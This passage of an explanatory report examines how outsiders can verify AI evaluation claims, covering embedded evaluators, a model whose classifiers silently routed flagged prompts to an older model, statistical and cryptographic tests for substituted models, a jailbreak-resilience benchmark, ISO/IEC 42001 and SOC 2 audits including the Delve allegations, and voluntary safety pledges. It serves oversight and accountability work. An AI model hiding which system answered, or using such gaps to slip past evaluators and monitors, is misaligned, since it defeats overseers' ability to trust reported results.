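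OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the check that most requires an evaluator inside the company.

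Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then at least tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

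### Is the tested model the one on sale?

None of these checks helps a customer whose model differs from the one the evaluator tested. OpenAI reported that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, but it released a different version in April 2025, which scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI also used a larger set of problems and perhaps less computing power, so the change of version may explain only part of the gap.

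When evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, a different model could answer some of the questions. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a log but not in the answer. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and evaluators could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

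Evaluators differed in how they scored Opus 4.8's substitute answers. Artificial Analysis published a blended score that included them for about 8% of tasks. The testing firm Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators searched the logs to separate the two models' work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, for 22.0% overall.

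The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but if every task counted equally, the three pass rates would imply that about 15% were diverted. The evaluators may have weighted tasks differently or counted some refusals another way, and a reader who noticed the discrepancy could ask them about this.

Measuring Fable 5 with its classifiers off would not have settled the matter, because the public could not use that version. Anthropic could also retune the classifiers at any time, so even a carefully measured score might soon be out of date.

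### Statistical tests for a substituted model

An evaluator can guard against a hidden substitution by saving the tested model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, then sending the same prompts to the product on sale. Individual answers vary by chance, so the evaluator compares the two collections. One measure is

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are answers from the tested model, y and y′ are answers from the product, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which their characters match. If one model wrote everything, answers should be about as similar between the collections as within them, and D will be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the labels "tested" and "product" and recalculates it. If only 1% of the shuffles produce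 a D at least as large, a substitution or some other change is likely.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed tests of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With about ten answers per prompt, their best test typically detected the changes they tried about 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released models. These differences do not prove dishonesty, since a service may compress a model to save memory or use different settings.

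Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If a company diverts one request in ten, D falls to about a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the evaluator needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. Fable 5's rerouting depended on the topic, so a test using only prompts about history or poetry would have missed it.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

In principle, a developer could prove which model produced a score without revealing the model. It would publish a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, a fingerprint that it can't later match to different parameters. With each answer, it would provide a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed model computed that answer from that question. If a product's answers came with proofs tied to the same fingerprint, a customer would know that the product used the tested model.

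The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If each GPQA Diamond question and its answer fitted into one pass, proving all 198 would take up to 50 hours. Leading models are much larger and may write tens of thousands of tokens per question. Later methods are faster, but proving a full run of an agent benchmark on such a model remains impractical.

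Secure hardware adds much less computing time. A chip with a protected area can run the model and sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software and parameters it loaded. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical queries. But users have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine, who may be the developer whose claim they want to check. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations.

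Both methods can show only that a particular model produced particular answers. The developer could still have trained the model on the questions, or run the test twenty times and submitted the proofs from the best run.

### Who pays, and who sees the questions?

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on a company. METR depends on companies for continued access, though not for evaluation fees. According to its *Featured Research*, it does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Its list of updates reports funding commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026.

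Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture carries more risk of a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators who argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in Anthropic's success.

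The right to block publication matters at least as much as money. OpenAI's review of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol changed none of the conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR has also criticized a company that gave it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Evaluators with confidential access therefore don't always approve of what they review, though a single critical review can't show how often they soften their findings.

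FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-known case of a developer paying for a test and seeing the questions. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder, then disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced o3's record score. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He accepted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems.

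Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Besiroglu described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check. A company could also use the problems to choose between versions of its model without training on them.

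Epoch AI has since disclosed its funding and OpenAI's access, run its own tests, and withheld some solutions from OpenAI. In Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 problems but not to another 20. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If seeing solutions had helped the model, one would expect it to have solved a larger share of the 28 than of the 20, unless the withheld problems were much easier. Withholding solutions can therefore also produce evidence in a developer's favor.

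### When the evidence has to stay secret

The conflict between secrecy and reproducibility is acute for MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, which measures how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. Publishing the attack prompts would help both attackers and developers who wanted to train their models to pass the test.

Maple and colleagues tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by known attack techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points. MLCommons publishes each model's overall gap, the scoring rubric and the measured error rates of its automated judge. It withholds the attack prompts, the code, the identity of the attacks, the models that make up the judge, and each model's results by type of harm.

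An outsider can still calculate the average gap for the larger models. The average was 7.57 points across all eight models and about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If all eight count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about half a point below zero, so the attacks made them no less safe on average. The overall average therefore describes neither group well.

But outsiders can't check the most important assumption, that the judge is equally accurate on plain and disguised requests. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If these rates are the same for both kinds of request, the measured gap will be 85% of the true gap, because the false alarms largely cancel out. If the judge makes more mistakes on disguised requests, part of the measured gap will be the judge's error. Someone would have to read the answers to find out, and MLCommons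 has not published them.

MLCommons keeps the complete record for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, a member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were implemented. An auditor from outside the consortium would be more convincing, particularly because some of the paper's authors work for companies that develop AI models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Audit trails and levels of assurance

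Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements its tests contain, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part would also get its own score. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. Such a trail would have shown earlier how many SWE-bench problems were faulty. But the trail mainly documents the benchmark, so readers would also need records of the runs, as Masters and colleagues propose.

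*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for safety claims. The levels rate how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, because the auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
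| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an API, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial access to systems, internal documents, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
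| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend that the leading companies reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but they also have the most experience of it.

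The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for published results. At level 1, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At level 2, they repeat some of its internal tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. METR's placement at Anthropic has some features of levels 2 and 3, but it is not full access because it excludes the model's architecture. OpenAI's pilots are nearer the lower levels because they are short and restrict interviews.

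Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the system changes in an important way. They propose an official body to oversee the auditors, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

### Checking one score

Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the second-best result on its leaderboard. Anyone with a calculator can learn a lot about this figure.

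An outsider can first convert the published percentage into a number of correct answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a score of 93.18% works out to about 184.5 correct answers. A single run can't produce half a correct answer, so the score is probably an average of two or more runs.

The next step is to check which model answered the questions. This score includes the answers that Opus 4.8 gave when Fable 5 refused. With refusals counted as failures, Vals AI's figure was 55.56%, or 110 questions, which ranked 94th. If both figures come from the same runs, the difference of 74.5 questions comes from refusals that Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, which means Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers.

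The two scores also limit how many questions Fable 5 can have refused per run. It refused at least the 74.5 that Opus 4.8 got right, and at most 88, because it answered 110 of the 198 correctly itself. It therefore attempted between 110 and 123.5 questions and got between 89% and 100% of them right. These limits are plausible because 112 of the benchmark's questions are about biology or chemistry, two of the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers screened.

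Chance also affects the ranking. A score of 93.18% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the second-place result is not clearly better than several below it. Fable 5's own accuracy is even less certain, because it is based on fewer questions and the classifiers determined which ones.

The last step is to run the test again through the API, with the fallback switched off, and count the refusals. That would cost little and replace the range of 89% to 100% with a single figure, although DeepLearning.AI reports that Anthropic had by then withdrawn its latest models. The published figures already support the narrow claim that a customer who switched on the fallback could expect about 93% on questions like these, but they don't establish that Fable 5 itself was the second-best model at answering them.

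## What does a certificate of conformance to an AI standard establish?

A certificate usually contains no test results, so readers usually can't check it the way they can recalculate a benchmark score from a few published figures. Its value depends on who examined the company, what they looked at, and who checks the examiners.

### Who vouches for whom

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish that standard, but they don't certify anyone. Schellman Compliance, a private certification body, audited Anthropic and issued the certificate. Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US body that assesses certifiers. Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another and agree to accept one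 another's work, under arrangements long run by the International Accreditation Forum. These arrangements are meant to let a customer in Japan rely on a certificate from an American certifier.

Each organisation in this chain checks only the next one down. An accreditation body reviews a certifier's methods and watches some of its audits, but it doesn't repeat the audit of a company such as Anthropic. Accreditation is usually optional, so an unaccredited firm can still sell certificates that mention ISO/IEC 42001.

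### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

The company first chooses the certificate's scope, which may be the whole organisation, one product line or one office. A company with ten AI products can seek a certificate that covers its management of only one.

The company then writes a statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of 38 controls, which are measures such as assessing how a system affects people, recording where training data came from and defining who is responsible for what. In the statement, the company lists the controls it applies and explains why it included some and excluded others. Two companies can therefore hold certificates for the same standard and apply different controls.

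The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's policies and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff and examine records to find out whether people follow the policies. They can read only a sample of the records. If a company skipped 25 of the 500 impact assessments it should have completed, an auditor who checks 20 of the 500 at random has about a 35% chance of finding none missing.

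Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works, for example because nobody has done any risk assessments. A minor one might be a single missing signature. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. For minor ones, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct them, so a newly certified company may still have known faults.

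The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the company needs a full renewal audit every three years. AI developers release models much more often, so a company may launch several between audits.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Auditing how an organisation manages AI takes knowledge that an ordinary quality auditor may not have. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for firms that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which firms are competent to do so.

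ISO/IEC (2025) require each auditor to have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and to have at least one year's experience with AI, 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. One year with AI is not much, although the team as a whole must cover the technical areas within the scope. For up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders may count audits of information security instead of audits of AI management, so a person with little experience of leading AI audits could lead one until the end of 2027.

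The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may not outsource the certification work.

The certifier also has to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do an adequate job without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. However, the certifier decides whether the material is needed, and outsiders don't usually learn what the client withheld.

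The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a customer can ask for the right document. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services.

### Procedures, not performance

The main limit of ISO/IEC 42001 is that, as a management-system standard, it sets no minimum level of accuracy or safety for a model.

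Two hypothetical companies sell software for sorting job applications. One sets a maximum error rate of 10%, measures 8% and records the result. The other sets a maximum of 1%, measures 2%, then investigates and corrects the fault. Both can conform to the standard, so a customer who sees only their certificates cannot tell which product makes fewer mistakes. A company whose model fails a dangerous-capability test could also hold a valid certificate, provided the company handles the failure as its procedures require.

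A certificate is evidence that, within its scope, the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, and follows up problems. Benchmarks can't measure these practices, but a hospital that expects to use a product for five years may care about them as much as about the current model's score. For assurance about the product itself, the hospital needs a product test or a product certification scheme. ISO/IEC allow certifiers to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate within such a scheme to avoid duplicate work, but the scheme has to add its own requirements for the product.

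### SOC 2, the NIST framework and European standards

AI companies often display a SOC 2 badge beside their ISO certificates. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report covers how a service provider protects its customers' data. Amy Pawlicki of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. A licensed accountant examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

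A SOC 2 examination can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Pawlicki objects to a uniform badge because two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different examinations. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Neither type establishes whether a chatbot's answers are correct or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

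NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has no official certification. It offers voluntary guidance on governing, identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. A consultant can assess a company against the framework and sell it a certificate, but that certificate does not mean NIST has approved the company.

In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet whichever requirements of the AI Act the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. By the end of 2025 the journal had listed none under the AI Act, though a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had gone out for public comment that October. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it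 doesn't carry the presumption. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption by itself either, so "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" and "compliant with the AI Act" are separate claims. A company that advertises the presumption should be able to give the standard's number and its entry in the Official Journal.

### How developers advertise their certificates

Anthropic announced its certificate under the headline "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". A customer could easily take "responsible AI" to describe the behaviour of Anthropic's models, which the standard does not assess. The text of the announcement is more exact. It describes an accredited certification of the company's AI management system and names both Schellman and ANAB, so a reader can check the chain of accreditation. A buyer needs the certificate as well as the announcement to find out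 which products and offices it covers. Schellman issued the certificate about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, so the newer rules for certifiers can have affected only later audits.

Amazon's announcement in November 2024 named Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe as the services covered. In July 2025, Microsoft announced a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot. Mastermind, which issued Microsoft's certificate, is accredited by the International Accreditation Service, another US body.

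A claim that names the services is easier to check, but it can still mislead. Bedrock and Foundry both offer models that other companies developed. Amazon's certificate concerns how Amazon manages Bedrock, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic trained a Claude model offered there. It also does not cover a start-up that builds a medical assistant on Bedrock.

Five overstatements are easy to make with a genuine standard. The examples are invented.

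| Overstatement | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched scope | A company certifies its management of one chatbot and calls itself "a certified AI company". | The scope printed on the certificate |
| "Aligned" presented like "certified" | A website puts "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" inside a round seal. | No certifier or certificate number |
| Unaccredited certifier | A consultant sets up a certification firm and certifies its own clients. | No entry in an accreditation body's directory |
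| Expired certificate | A seal stays on the website after the company skips its renewal audit. | The expiry date, or the certifier's records |
| Supplier's certificate | A start-up displays its cloud provider's certificate as if it were its own. | The company name on the certificate |

A company without a certificate can also claim that its product meets a standard, as accessiBe did for its web-accessibility tool before the US Federal Trade Commission took action against it.

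### The Delve case

These checks all assume that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US start-up with many AI companies among its customers, of undermining that assumption for hundreds of audits. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an information-security standard. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts its valuation at $300 million. The accusations do not concern ISO/IEC 42001, but certificates for that standard also depend on an independent auditor.

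The case began in late December 2025, when an anonymous email told several hundred Delve customers that a Google spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports was open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. A few days later Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, wrote to customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public, that it linked to draft reports, and that their audits remained valid.

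In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for one of those customers and to have investigated with people from others. They analysed 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the reports, and the same ungrammatical sentence about policies appeared in 492.

The auditors' supposed findings were also identical. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the company's response to security incidents because there had been none, with the same verb missing from the sentence each time. All 259 also stated that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about two in a million.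 The statement about customers was therefore almost certainly template text, and it was probably false for some of the companies.

DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions itself. Some drafts contained test results and a final verdict before the customer had supplied a signature or a description of its business. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve provided ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. It claims that more than 99% of recent customers used one of two audit firms, and that these firms approved the reports without proper checks.

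By DeepDelver's own account, the writer's company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, gave customers false answers about its security and kept quiet while it tried to win their business. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable, but the writer is not neutral because the company has a reason to blame Delve.

Delve denies the accusations, and its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not issue reports. According to Delve, its software collects evidence and produces a draft, then licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final report. Delve adds that customers can choose their own auditor, that shared wording is normal because companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit.

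Templates are a good explanation for similar descriptions of controls, but a weaker one for identical test results, which should depend on what the auditor found. However, both sides describe the leaked files as drafts, so the final reports could be sound if the auditors later carried out real tests and replaced the draft conclusions. The leaked text alone doesn't show whether they did.

In early April, Delve's founders also shifted their emphasis to an alleged attack. Kaushik claimed in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He published a screenshot that he said showed the attacker copying the audit spreadsheet. This is compatible with his earlier explanation, since someone could have deliberately copied a document that Delve had exposed by mistake. Even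 if the attack happened as he describes, it wouldn't explain why the reports were so alike.

In the same statement, Delve apologised to customers and conceded that it had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. It promised to drop audit firms that did not meet its standards, offered all active customers free new audits and security tests, and stopped any automation that interacted with auditors' work. These steps suggest that Delve saw weaknesses in its process, but they are not an admission of fraud.

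### What happened after the accusations

Inc. reports that Delve's customers Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. Scape, another customer, told its users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, according to The Tech (2026), although Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Accorp, one of the accused audit firms, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy blog Development Corporate.

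In February 2026, before the accusations became public, the AICPA warned accountants about fast, cheap SOC 2 reports in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "Fast and Easy" Threaten SOC Credibility*. It has since tightened peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. Its *Reviewer Alert* (May 2026) discusses the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor.

The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the new approach without naming Delve. A reviewer who reads only one report can't tell that it matches hundreds of others, so when there are signs of risk, such as an implausibly short timetable, reviewers should compare several reports, often about five. A firm's work does not meet professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because it has not considered each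 client's circumstances. Auditors who signed reports like the leaked drafts without proper testing would therefore have fallen short of those standards even if Delve had done nothing wrong. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews directly from June 1.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports no finding by a court or regulator. It warns that customers that relied on faulty reports may be legally liable, particularly if they handle medical records.

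The central accusation remains unproven. Nobody has publicly established who decided the conclusions in the final reports, how much testing the auditors did, or whether Delve's managers knew of any fraud. As Scape's reply implies, a poor audit also doesn't prove that a customer's security was poor. The auditors' working papers would settle much of this, because they should record which evidence the auditors examined and when. Investigators could compare those dates with the dates of the drafts.

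### Who pays the auditor?

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor for both SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. A strict auditor risks losing the client to a more lenient one, and the company's customers who rely on the result have no say in the choice.

A software vendor that refers clients to auditors can make the problem worse. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about depending on one vendor for many of their clients. It also warns against letting the vendor set deadlines or the audit fee, and against contracts that forbid the accountant and the vendor from criticising each other. Promising clients a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules on advertising.

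DeepDelver's account of buying Delve's service shows how far competition can push prices down. Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test in which security experts would try to break into the customer's systems. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the security test, the testers would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. DeepDelver says that Delve ran only an automated scan.

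Defenders of the system reply that auditors have a lot to lose. An accreditation body can suspend a certifier, and a state board can discipline an accountant. The Journal of Accountancy's February article adds that accountants can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on their behalf. ISO/IEC require certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover, but this does not include product liability for harm that a client's AI system causes. Pawlicki says that most SOC reports come from credible firms that do the work properly. She speaks for the accountants' own professional body and gives no figures, but Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* also suggests that the alleged practices are unusual, though it says nobody can tell how widespread they are.

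These penalties deter bad audits only if such audits are likely to be detected. According to AICPA, when a firm does SOC 2 work, peer reviewers must already include some of it in their sample. Yet the similarities among Delve's reports became public through a leaked spreadsheet, and the instruction to compare several reports came afterwards. The accountants' peer review doesn't cover ISO certificates, which depend on the accreditation bodies' own checks.

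### How to check a certificate

A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 seal should ask for the certificate itself. The certificate should name the company making the claim, and its scope should include the product being sold. The buyer can then ask for the version of the statement of applicability that the certificate cites, and check which controls the company excluded and why. A buyer of a medical model, for example, should want a very good reason for excluding controls on the quality of training data.

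A recognised accreditation body's directory should list the certifier as accredited to certify to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation for information security alone is not enough. A certifier can also suspend a certificate before it expires, and the copy on the company's website will look the same. The certifier can confirm the current status, and many accredited certificates also appear in the International Accreditation Forum's CertSearch database.

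A buyer needs the full SOC 2 report, including the auditor's tests and any failures. The buyer should check which of the five subjects the report covers, whether it is Type I or Type II, and when the testing took place. State boards of accountancy can confirm that the audit firm is licensed. IANS also suggests asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with the company's compliance software vendor, how many clients it audits each year, and whether it designed its own tests.

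A report's text can contain warning signs. A conclusion about cyber incidents beside a control on insurance, as in all 259 of Delve's leaked Type II drafts, suggests that nobody read the report carefully. For an important purchase, the buyer can pick five or ten controls at random and ask the supplier for recent evidence of each. For an AI supplier, that might include the last impact assessment for the model on offer, with its date, the approver's name and a record of the resulting changes.

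## How is adherence to voluntary AI safety codes and pledges checked?

Unlike a certificate, a voluntary pledge has no certifier to consult, and usually nobody is responsible for checking whether a company kept it. Researchers and campaign groups have therefore begun to score companies using public documents. These scores are more informative when the pledge is worded precisely and the companies publish more.

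### Four sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's parameters) from theft, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. The text is three pages long and often vague. For example, it commits companies to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without specifying any action. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could argue that it did not apply to its existing products.

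At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and handles severe risks and setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This is a much firmer promise than those made to the White House, but each company sets its own thresholds. Outsiders can at least check whether a framework exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one and six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI.

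The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can use the code to show that they comply. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

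The Office supervises signatories mainly by monitoring whether they follow the code. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements, and they can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Before the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, its checks depended on companies' cooperation. Much of this supervision is confidential, so it is hard for the public to judge how strict it is.

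The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing, and give the results to a committee of its board.

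Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) call for "robust" controls but don't define the term. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor and a board committee but may never see those findings.

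On October 4 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Its first task is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report's subject is much broader than whether six companies have kept their promises.

| Pledge | How precise it is | Who checks | What follows a breach |
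|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Mostly vague | No appointed body | No penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | Clear duty to publish a framework; companies set the thresholds | No appointed body | No penalty |
| EU code, 2025 | The most detailed | The AI Office | Possible action under the AI Act |
| White House accord, 2026 | Four named layers, no required level of safety | An outside auditor for each company | No legal penalty |

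### From a promise to a score

Outside scorers divide a promise into criteria, search for evidence that a company meets each one, and award points or grades. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, applied it to the safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a looser version to grade companies' safety practices in general.

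| What was scored | Companies | Criteria | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 | 30, each yes or no | OpenAI, 83.3% | 50% (median) | Apple, 13.3% |
| Safety frameworks | 12 | 65, each from 0% to 100% | Anthropic, 34% | 18% (median) | Cohere, 8% |
| Safety practices in general | 9 | 37, combined into letter grades | Anthropic, C+ | D− (fifth of nine) | Mistral, F |

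The percentages can't be compared between rows. Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments and 34% on its safety framework because the first study gave credit for fairly modest steps and the second used a very demanding standard.

One of the White House commitments was to "empower" trust and safety teams, which work to prevent misuse of a company's products. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Two researchers scored every company on every criterion, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole group discussed any disagreements.

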